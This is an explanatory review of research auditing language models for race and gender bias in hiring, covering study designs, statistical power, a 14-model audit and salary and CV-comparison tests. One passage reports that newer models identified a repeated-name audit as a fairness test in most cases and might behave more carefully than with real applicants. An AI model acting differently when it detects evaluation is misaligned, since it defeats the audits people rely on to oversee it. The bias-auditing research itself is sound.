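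Much of this sensitivity probably has little to do with the names themselves. Nghiem and colleagues also produced each summary twice under the same name. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where changing the name made an unusually large difference to the wording, rerunning the same name did too. This variation between runs still makes decisions about applicants arbitrary, and removing names from résumés would not make such a model reliable.

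### Full factorial designs with ordinary regression

None of the methods so far shows whether a name or school effect is large compared with the things that ought to matter. A full factorial design does this by varying several details at once and testing every combination. An ordinary regression then estimates the weight of each:

score = α + β₁(school) + β₂(experience) + β₃(skills) + … + error

Every school appears equally often with every level of experience and skill, so the estimated effect of each detail doesn't include the effects of the others. When each detail has two levels, its coefficient is the difference between the average scores at those levels.

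In an invented example, a candidate with five years' experience scores 8.0 with a famous university and 7.8 with an unknown one. With one year's experience, the scores are 6.0 and 5.4. The school effect is the average of 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.4 points. The experience effect is the average of 2.0 and 2.4, or 2.2 points, more than five times as large. But these averages don't show that the school matters three times as much for the less experienced candidate. To measure that difference, the regression needs an interaction term, which lets the effect of one detail depend on another.

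*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to freelance software developers in France. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 172,800 combinations of candidate and project on a 10-point scale. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, distant skills lowered it by 0.7, and a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by 0.06. The average effects of female and Arabic names were 0.002 points or less.

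The effect of an Arabic name nearly disappeared in the average because it was slightly negative for strong candidates and slightly positive for some weak ones. An Arabic name lowered the score of a perfectly matched candidate by 0.026 points, but the penalty for inexperience was 0.071 points smaller for candidates with Arabic names. Both effects are tiny here, but large effects could cancel out in the same way.

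The weights also depend on which levels the researchers compare. Going from five years of experience to one is a drastic change for a job that asks for five, but going from a master's to a bachelor's degree is a modest one. Comparing a doctorate with no degree might have made education look much more important. Concluding that one specific change matters more than another is therefore safer than concluding that experience matters more than education.

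To measure the effect of a school, a study has to separate the institution from the level of the degree. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) varies the degree from bachelor's to doctorate and, independently, the university across three bands of selectivity. Each band contains four real universities, so the quirks of any one are less likely to be mistaken for an effect of prestige.

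*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs each of three names with each of four universities, MIT and one each in Chile, Colombia and Ecuador. Each university represents a different tier. The design can show that a model favors MIT over the University of Guayaquil, but it can't separate the effects of a university's rank and country. Because the paper uses only one name for each origin, it also can't show whether an effect comes from Arabic names in general or only from "Omar Al-Hassan".

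The main practical limit is the number of combinations, which doubles with each added yes/no detail. Five details give 32 profiles, and ten give 1,024. Many combinations will also be rare or implausible, so the average across all of them may not describe the applicants an employer gets.

### Statistical power and findings of no bias

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For McNemar's test, the smallest gap a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly 2.8 × √(W + B)/N. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which had 1,396 split pairs out of 24,024, that gap is about 0.4 percentage points. A study with 500 pairs and the same flip rate would have had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting the model's 2.12-point gap.

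Researchers sometimes overestimate the statistical power of their tests. Basu and Chakraborty write that 50 examples give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a flip rate of 10 percent against their 5 percent baseline. For a one-sided exact test at the 5 percent level, that chance is actually about 38 percent. The test needs at least six flips out of 50 for a significant result, and a true rate of 10 percent produces five on average. Reaching 80 percent power would take between 150 and 200 examples.

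A large number of scores can also make a study seem more statistically powerful than it is. The study by Iso and colleagues has 384,000 scores but at most ten résumés per occupation, and Nghiem and colleagues cite it as an example of small samples that limit the power to detect subtle effects.

One way to check an audit is to plant a bias of known size in the data and see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this with rankings of emergency patients in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

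They also decided in advance to call a result null only if they could rule out an effect larger than 0.067 places in a ranking of four candidates, the size of an effect from an earlier study of charitable aid. In hiring, they could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places. In lending and triage, their data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 places. None of the three areas showed a significant effect, but only the hiring result was good evidence that any penalty was small.

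### Choices that affect all four methods

A model's scoring scale limits which effects an analysis can detect. If a model gives only whole-number scores, a small preference will either change a score by a full point or not at all. Averaging over many different résumés can reveal such a preference, but rescoring the same few may not. Effects are also harder to measure when most scores are near the top of the scale. In an experiment in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), the average hiring score was about 95 out of 100, and 14 percent of scores were exactly 100. A candidate with a score of 100 can't score any higher, so the measured effects may be too small.

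Converting scores into decisions requires an arbitrary cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can reverse the direction of a gap between groups. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often if a 4 was enough. This doesn't show that the model was biased, because the applicants had different qualifications and the estimates were imprecise.

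Ranking candidates avoids cut-offs but introduces an order effect. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an advantage at least comparable to any effect of the candidate's name. If an audit always listed the White-named candidate first, this advantage would look like racial bias.

Repeated runs help to separate systematic differences in a model's scores from random variation. Hoffmann and colleagues scored every combination three times and used the average, although only 2.48 percent of combinations got different scores across the three runs. But an analysis that counts ten runs on one résumé as ten independent observations, as if each run had used a different résumé, will overstate how certain its results are.

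Averaging can also change the system under test. When Bellibatlu and colleagues took the majority verdict of five runs, self-contradiction fell by 39 percent. That figure applies to employers who also run the model five times, but most presumably run it once.

Names signal more than race and gender. Morla and colleagues found that a model could identify the intended race from the names on their list almost perfectly, but the social class it inferred also varied with race. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested favoured more popular names and names associated with older people, as well as female and stereotypically White names. If the Black names on a list are also rarer or suggest younger people, the measured race effect will include the model's preferences about popularity and age.

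Using several names per group, matched as closely as possible on popularity and age, reduces the problem but can't fully separate race from class. Cues other than names may also give different results. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

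An average across occupations can hide opposite effects. For the second version of Mistral, Iso and colleagues report average lasso coefficients for women's colleges, relative to the Ivy League, of −0.19 in male-dominated occupations, 0.18 in balanced ones and −0.07 in female-dominated ones. The equally weighted average of the three is −0.03, which would suggest that attending a women's college rather than an Ivy League one had almost no effect.

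The obvious remedy is to report each occupation separately, but this requires much more data. With 40 tests at the 5 percent level, about two will be significant by chance even if the model has no bias. A stricter threshold prevents most of these false alarms but makes real effects harder to detect.

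## Have race and gender gaps shrunk in newer models?

In the broadest test so far of whether name effects have changed over time, Gao and colleagues had 14 models judge the same candidates. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names and men. No later model clearly favoured either, and most leaned towards Black names and women. Most of their racial gaps were also smaller than GPT-3.5-turbo's. It is much less certain that newer training explains the change, because other researchers who tested GPT-3.5-turbo got different results.

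### Fourteen models and the same 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues drew 6,007 US job postings from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, choosing them to match the mix of large companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment. They identified entry-level jobs by words in the title, such as "analyst" or "assistant". For each posting, they invented four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender. Only the first and last names differed, and these came from the lists of distinctively Black and White names in the two best-known human experiments. Removing incomplete records left 24,024 pairs.

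In the gender test, each candidate appeared under four names: a Black man's, a Black woman's, a White man's and a White woman's. The test compared men with women of the same race, for a total of 48,048 pairs. Grok-4.1-fast was included only in the race test.

A gap in the table is positive if the model advanced White candidates or men more often, and negative if it advanced Black candidates or women more often. "ns" marks gaps that are not statistically significant. The flip rates come from the published counts of pairs in which only one candidate advanced. Each company's models appear together, oldest first.

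| Model | "Yes" rate in race test (%) | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Race flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 91 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 48 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8 |
| GPT-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 13 | −0.16 ns | −0.68 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | 78 | −0.14 ns | +0.11 ns | 7.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 25 | −0.35 ns | −5.80 | 9.5 |
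| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 42 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 52 | −0.16 ns | −0.53 | 3.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (Google) | 40 | −0.37 | −0.03 ns | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 53 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 44 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2 |
| Grok-4.1-fast (xAI) | 58 | −0.40 | not tested | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 49 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6 |
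| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 65 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9 |

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names. Seven still did under a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of models tested, but Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast did not. In the gender test, ten of the 12 later models favoured women, or nine under the stricter threshold.

For the four later models without a significant racial gap, the 95 percent intervals rule out a preference for White names larger than 0.27 points. None of the later models comes close to the 2.1-point gap among human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

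### A reversed gap is more than a smaller one

GPT-4o-mini's racial gap is 71 percent smaller than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but it runs in the opposite direction. The gap moved 2.73 points, from +2.12 to −0.61, and now disadvantages applicants with White names. If developers had only weakened the old bias, the gap would have shrunk towards zero without reversing. Something else seems to have reversed it, and Gao and colleagues suspect post-training. They also point out that a preference in either direction violates the basic requirement of equal treatment. An employer could not defend the new gap by saying that it favours a group that used to lose out.

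The racial gaps also shrank. Twelve of the 13 later models have a gap below 2.12 points in either direction, and the median size is 0.61 points. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, at 3.01 points, but even that may be misleading because GPT-3.5-turbo output "yes" for 91 percent of candidates, which left few rejections for a name to affect.

Comparing odds, the number of acceptances per rejection, accounts for this. GPT-3.5-turbo's odds of accepting a candidate were about 30 percent higher with a White name, while Llama-3.1-8B's were only about 13 percent higher with a Black name. By this measure, GPT-3.5-turbo had the strongest racial preference of all 14 models.

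The largest gender gap in the audit, however, was in a newer model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, and it favored women. The model accepted only a quarter of candidates, but it advanced women at a rate 5.80 percentage points higher than men. The odds of acceptance were about 36 percent higher for women in Claude 3 Haiku, compared with about 27 percent higher for men in the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

The audit shows that newer models favour one group less consistently, but it can't show that they ignore names. In eight of the 13 later models, the two candidates in a pair got different answers more often than they did from GPT-3.5-turbo, though that model's high acceptance rate limited how often its answers could differ. GPT-5.4-mini has almost no average gap by race or gender, yet its decision changed in 7.4 percent of the Black–White pairs. Gao and colleagues did not measure a noise baseline,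 so some of those changes may be a reaction to any change in wording.

### The OpenAI and Llama series

Gao and colleagues compare three of the OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) favoured neither. The gender gap also reversed and then shrank, from +1.92 to −1.85 to +0.11. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training first overcorrected and then became more precise.

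Gao and colleagues leave GPT-oss-120b out of this trend. Its gaps would fit, since it came out between the other two newer models and has a small racial gap and a moderate gender gap. But its "yes" rate was 13 percent in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, even though the prompt was the same and the candidates were similar. No other model's rate differed by more than nine points between the tests. The researchers do not explain the difference, and until someone does, this model's results deserve less weight than the others.

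The other companies' models do not show the same return to neutrality on race. The four models from 2026 favoured Black names by an average of 0.86 points, slightly more than the average of 0.76 points for the nine from 2024 and 2025. GLM-5.1, the newest model, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

Gender gaps look smaller in the latest models. The 2026 models favoured women by 0.34 points on average, compared with 1.53 for the 2024 and 2025 models, or 0.92 without Claude 3 Haiku. Only four models are from 2026, so testing a few more could easily change these averages.

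The two Llama models are harder to compare over time because they also differ in size. Llama-3.1-8B, from July 2024, favoured Black names by 3.01 points. Llama-3.3-70B, from four months later, had almost no racial gap, but it has nearly nine times as many parameters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that size may affect the reversal. They did not test Llama-3.1-70B, which would be a fairer comparison because it belongs to the same generation as the 8B model. Iso and colleagues did test it and found no name effects. This suggests that size explains the difference rather than date, though their study used a different task and different names.

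Increasing model size does not reliably remove the gap either. Qwen3.5-397B has more than five times as many parameters as Llama-3.3-70B, yet it favoured Black names by more than a point.

### Is the release date really the cause?

The evidence for a generational change includes only one older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, so a difference between 2023 and later years can't be distinguished from a peculiarity of that model.

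The "gpt-3.5-turbo" model that Gao and colleagues audited may not have been from 2023. They date it to May 2023, but OpenAI lists no dated version from that month. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the name refers to version 0125, from January 2024. OpenAI shut down its March and June 2023 versions in September 2024, well before the audit. The November 2023 version was still running, but users had to request it by its full name.

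The switch happened automatically. *Will gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 be unusable soon after 0125 launch?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's announcement that the general model name would point to the new version two weeks after launch.

Unless Gao and colleagues asked for the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they tested the January version, which was released only two months before Claude 3 Haiku. In that case, the line between older and newer models does not fall between 2023 and 2024, where their paper puts it. The January version could still count as an older generation in a looser sense, because it updated an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. OpenAI scheduled the model's shutdown for October 23, 2026, so other researchers probably can't rerun the test.

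Many of the newer models are small or cheap versions, as names like "mini", "flash" and "fast" suggest. The audit includes none of the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so its results may not apply to employers who use those models.

For the GPT-5 family, the researchers also switched off reasoning, the step in which some models work through a problem before answering. They asked every model for a one-word answer. Employers may well leave reasoning on. In an exploratory test of two newer models, Vohra and Ravikiran found that reasoning brought the difference between Black and White candidates' ratings closer to zero.

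Gao and colleagues also cite a correlation between racial and gender gaps across models as evidence that the same training shifted both. The correlation is about 0.3 for the 13 models tested for both, but it disappears when GPT-3.5-turbo is left out. Among the newer models, a strong preference for Black names does not predict a strong preference for women, so if training caused both reversals, it did not shift the two gaps in fixed proportion. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap and a modest gender gap, while Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gender gap and no significant racial gap.

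### Four studies of GPT-3.5-turbo disagree

The finding that newer models reversed an old bias holds only if GPT-3.5-turbo had that bias. Four research teams tested GPT-3.5-turbo on job applications and got four different results.

| Study | What the model saw | What it gave | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Invented profile; employer, job title, place and date | Yes or no | White names favoured | Men favoured |
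| Iso and colleagues | Real résumé; full job description | Score from 1 to 10 | Almost no effect | No effect |
| An and colleagues | Invented résumé; usually just a job title | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men scored lower than White men, Black women higher than White women | Women favoured |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real application with interview transcript; job description | Rating from 1 to 5 | Minority candidates favoured | Women favoured |

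The conflict between Gao and Iso is the easiest to explain, because Iso and colleagues could have missed an effect of this size. If a Black name made GPT-3.5-turbo take one point off its score in 2.12 percent of cases, the average score would fall by only 0.02 points on the 10-point scale. Black names made up a quarter of Iso and colleagues' list, so by the formula for a single yes/no variable, their lasso would give a gap that small a nonzero coefficient only if the penalty λ were below about 0.004. They do not report λ.

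One small effect remained in occupations where White workers are overrepresented. GPT-3.5-turbo's coefficient for Black names there was −0.0097, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found.

The names also matter, because Iso and colleagues' list had no distinctively African American ones. Iso and colleagues also gave their model a full job description and a list of things to consider, while Gao and colleagues gave theirs no description of the job's duties or requirements. The name may have influenced Gao and colleagues' model more because it had less other information.

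In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs in five large states, drawing the education, experience and skills at random from real distributions. GPT-3.5 scored women 0.45 points higher than men on a 100-point scale, and Black men 0.30 points lower than White men. Low sensitivity can't explain these results, because the gender effect is in the opposite direction to the one Gao and colleagues found.

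These differences are tiny, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of candidates would pass. Black women's pass rate would be 1.7 percentage points higher than that of similar White men, White women's would be 1.4 points higher, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower.

An and colleagues found that Black women scored 0.16 points higher than White women, which offset about half of the penalty for Black men. The racial gap averaged over both genders was only 0.07 points. Gao and colleagues' newer audit reports only this kind of average for race, so a model that strongly favoured Black women could appear to favour Black candidates in general while still penalising Black men. Their gender test included all four combinations of race and gender, so they could check this, but they don't report the comparison.

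An and colleagues later extended their test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b, as summarised in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). All five models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. Four of the five date from 2024, when the models Gao and colleagues tested had supposedly stopped disadvantaging Black candidates.

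The findings of Gaebler and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with those of Gao's team. Gaebler's team obtained real applications to a Texas school district through a public records request, and made eight versions of each by changing the name, pronouns and other clues to race and gender. GPT-3.5 rated women higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates higher than White ones. In the *Supplemental Material* to the published article, the researchers identify the model as version 0125, probably the one that Gao and colleagues used. If so, the same version favoured White names in one study and minority candidates in the other, and the release date can't explain the difference.

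Gaebler and colleagues ruled out several obvious explanations for the effects. They reran the test without the interview transcripts, without first asking for a written summary, with the employer changed to a mostly White district in West Virginia, and with four rewordings of the prompt. The effects varied only modestly. An and colleagues also got similar results when they added a full job posting to their prompt.

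GPT-3.5-turbo might mark down weak candidates with Black names and mark up strong candidates with Black names, but this is untested. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the model accepted 91 percent of candidates, so a name could change the result only for the weakest. Gaebler and colleagues found the largest differences when only the highest ratings counted as a pass. Gao and colleagues could have tested this possibility by asking the model to accept a smaller share of their candidates.

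Two earlier résumé audits of GPT-3.5's June 2023 version also reached conflicting results, according to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither.

Models also favored women and minority candidates well before what Gao and colleagues call the new generation. Gaebler and colleagues first tested eight models, including Claude 2 and Claude Instant, both from 2023. Women scored moderately higher across the models, and minority candidates generally did too. The published article, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 models and reaches much the same conclusion. The differences amount to a few percentage points in hiring rates.

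*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found significant bias against men in at least one industry in seven of ten models, and the bias was worst in healthcare. Results from several teams therefore support a shift towards favouring women, but the evidence for an earlier preference for men in résumé screening comes mainly from Gao and colleagues' result for one model. Results on race are more mixed, and findings can also differ by task. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* found that models retrieving résumés for a job preferred White names in 85.1 percent of cases, and salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' study favoured men.

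### Models from later in 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer and mostly stronger models in September 2026: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. Each model judged 12 invented résumés under 40 names. No difference between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the models gave yes-or-no answers, they advanced résumés with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names, with an interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more.

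This result is encouraging, but it covers only 12 résumés. Each racial group had ten names, so the five models made about 600 decisions per group, and a gap of 0.2 points is roughly one decision. Such a narrow interval from so few decisions suggests that the models gave nearly every version of a résumé the same answer. Most of the 12 candidates were probably clear acceptances or rejections. Gao and colleagues' 6,006 postings would have produced many more borderline cases, where a name is most likely to change the decision.

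Qwen3.5-397B appears in both audits. It favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' test, but Vohra and Ravikiran combine five models in one estimate, so we can't tell whether it did so again. Their 1-to-5 ratings slightly favoured Black candidates, who scored 0.047 points higher than White ones. The difference was positive in four of the five models but was not statistically significant after the correction.

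Newer models may also behave differently because they can recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for. In 89 percent of cases, the models called it a fairness or bias test. When the four applications differed in quality, only 2 percent of the answers mentioned such a test. A model that recognises an audit might be more careful than with real applicants, so researchers have more reason to disguise tests of newer models.

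No published name audit seems to cover GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 yet. Even Keita and colleagues' November 2026 study used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

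## Do those gains hold in other hiring tasks?

The gains don't reliably hold in other hiring tasks. A model that treats names almost evenly in a simple yes-or-no test can show a gap of several points when the prompt describes the employer. The same model may choose women more often when comparing two CVs, yet suggest a higher salary for the male version of a CV.

### Adding details about the employer

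In two earlier tests, a simple instruction not to discriminate had removed race and gender bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked whether such instructions would still work in a prompt closer to what an employer might write.

They gave models 111 real information technology résumés with the names changed and asked whether to interview each candidate. Some prompts added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Others told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

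Without the added details, four open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run, had gaps below 2 percentage points. With Meta's details added, all four showed a clear bias, and Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap was about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and it reached 15 with some individual instructions. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

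Gemini 2.5 Flash was also in the 14-model audit, where it favoured Black names by only 0.37 points. Both studies asked for a yes or no and named the firm and the location, so adding the firm and location is probably not enough to produce the larger gap. The culture description might be enough, but the studies also used different candidates and instructions.

Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase in Meta's description about wanting people from all backgrounds, an obvious possible cause of the gaps, but the gaps in the commercial models stayed about the same size. Gaps in the same direction also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir. The instructions against bias could themselves have pushed the models towards minority candidates. The main comparison can't rule this out, because every condition included such an instruction.

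Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap when the prompt included Meta's description. The gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10 percent of candidates. (For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.) An employer who checked for bias and later made hiring more selective could therefore bring the bias back without changing anything related to race.

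These prompts were more realistic than earlier ones, but they typically lacked a detailed job description, which a real screener would nearly always have. Such a description might give the model better grounds for its decision and reduce the influence of the candidate's name.

### Choosing between two CVs

Some employers ask a model to compare applicants directly. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. The test covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each. Every model received each pair twice, with the names swapped the second time.

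The 22 models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and the preference was statistically significant in every model. A model that judged only the CVs, or only their order, would pick one woman and one man across the two showings of a pair. The woman therefore won both showings more often than the man did, by a margin of about 14 percent of all pairs. Stating each candidate's gender on the CV raised the women's share to 58.9 percent. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated the labels between men and women, the preference disappeared.

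The same models also scored each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women again scored higher, but by only 0.09 standard deviations, which Rozado calls negligible, and the difference was not statistically significant for any individual model. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that similar CVs can get the same score, whereas a model choosing between them has to pick one.

The contrast between the two tasks is smaller than those descriptions suggest. If the score differences were roughly bell-shaped, a model that always picked the higher-scoring CV would choose the woman about 53 percent of the time. Forcing a choice would then roughly double the preference. No individual model reached significance, which is odd because the pooled test has a t-statistic of 16.1. If the 22 models contributed equally, they would average about 3.4 each, which is normally significant. The individual tests may have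 used fewer data points.

The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the first CV in the prompt 63.5 percent of the time, and 21 of the 22 had a significant preference for it. An employer who listed applicants alphabetically would favor people whose surnames start with A.

Language models wrote the CVs and job descriptions in this test, and the two candidates in each pair were deliberately similar. The 56.9 percent figure therefore applies to close contests. It would probably be lower in an ordinary pool of applicants, where one person is often clearly better.

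### Picking the better candidate

A model that treats groups alike may still fail to identify the better candidate. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés for which the right answer was known. For each of 186 job descriptions from the recruitment platform Greenhouse, they had a model write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by removing some required ones. Nine models compared the résumés and could decline to choose.

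When two candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 87 percent of the time on résumés written by Claude and 93 percent on those written by Gemini. The rates were 83 and 90 percent for GPT-5, 50 and 59 percent for GPT-4o-mini, and 44 and 50 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, the rates rose to 99 percent on both sets for Claude Sonnet 4, and to 98 and 99 percent for GPT-5.

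In the median model, 93 percent of errors were refusals to choose. A refusal is less harmful than choosing the weaker candidate if a person then reviews the case. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker candidate in 65 percent of its errors.

Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs of candidates with identical qualifications but different race or gender cues, where the right answer was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99 percent of the time and GPT-5 98 percent, compared with 37 percent for Gemma 3 12B and 18 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.3 70B declined 96 percent of the time, but it also declined in 26 percent of the software pairs where one candidate was better, so some of its apparent fairness reflects a general tendency to decline.

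When the researchers made models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models selected White men least often overall and tended to favour women and Black candidates. GPT-5 selected each group at almost the same rate, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not, even though it was the best at identifying the stronger candidate in a separate test. The preferences were weaker or reversed for a sales job that required German.

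When one candidate was better qualified, the models overrated candidates from each group at similar rates. A name or group cue seems to matter mostly when two candidates are otherwise similar, which also fits Rozado's result.

Some of the cues were awards from a "National Association of {Demographic Group} Professionals". If the researchers filled in that template literally for White men, many readers would find the organisation suspicious. With stated cues such as these, models wrongly chose White men over an equally qualified candidate 14 percent of the time, compared with an average of 24 percent for the other groups. The oddity of the award might explain part of the difference, a problem that cues based on names don't have.

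An older ranking method gave nearly the opposite result on race. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert a job description and a résumé into lists of numbers and measure how close the two are. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes significant racial, gender and intersectional bias in the rankings. The models preferred White names in most comparisons and favoured women's names in only 11.1 percent of cases (cited by Keita and colleagues). Brookings describes Black men as especially disadvantaged. Embedding models don't write answers as chatbots do, so finding no bias in a chatbot is poor evidence about a search tool that uses an embedding model to decide which résumés a recruiter sees first.

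### Opposite gaps in different occupations

The models Rozado tested preferred women in all 70 professions, although the result for carpenters was not significant. The preference was stronger in professions with more women (correlation 0.48). A newer study found that which gender benefits can depend on the occupation.

In *Automating inequality?*, published in the journal PNAS in November 2026, researchers had language models write résumés for men and women and then evaluate them. The main experiment produced 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the six models as Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, GPT 5.4, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2. If the researchers divided the work evenly, each model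 wrote 60 résumés per occupation.

Women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10 percent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80 percent. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero.

The researchers also simulated a shortlist. In the occupations with the fewest women, female candidates made the list 4.8 percentage points less often than men. This gap is larger than most of the gender gaps in the 14-model audit.

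Bias appeared both in how the models described candidates and in how they scored them. The models more often described women as friendly and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that rarely earn a promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a program they had trained to identify the candidate's gender from the résumé was still right 81 percent of the time. The models also scored the same document differently when only the stated gender changed, so the wording was not the only source of bias.

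In an earlier experiment, ChatGPT also both wrote and scored résumés. It made hypothetical women younger and gave them shorter work histories (Stanford University, 2025). It then rated older men highest, even though their résumés started from the same information as the women's. An audit that begins with finished résumés would miss the bias introduced in writing them.

Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar occupational pattern in Mexico. They used one model to score more than 14,000 artificial CVs and switched only the candidate's name and stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher under a man's name for jobs such as truck driving, and men's CVs scored higher under a woman's name for nursing and primary school teaching.

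SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) quotes Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, on the PNAS paper. He thinks this cancelling out explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. This plausibly explains some of the disagreement, since two audits with different mixes of jobs would get different averages from the same model. It can't explain Rozado's results, because women came out ahead even in professions with very few women. Those results seem to combine the occupational pattern with a general preference for women.

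The explanation also raises doubt about findings of little or no bias in other audits. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no average gender gap in the 14-model audit, but that average covered many entry-level jobs, and gaps in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

### Estimating a salary

A salary estimate has no cut-off, so it can show differences too small to change a yes-or-no decision. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public dataset and made 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. They gave every version to five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) twice, once with the model in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior HR expert.

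The male version had the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, or $756 to $2,715 a year. For scale, the researchers cite an EU rule that requires employers to carry out a joint pay assessment if they can't justify a gender pay gap of 5 percent or more in a category of workers. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model. With the ordinary recruiter, for example, 19 of the 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

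These gender gaps do not come from names alone. The female versions of the résumés included an adjective such as "empathetic" and the male versions one such as "decisive", and both had gendered phrases about leadership and colleagues. To separate the effect of names and pronouns from that of wording, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and paired each set of names and pronouns with each set of wording. They ran this test on four models because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by then.

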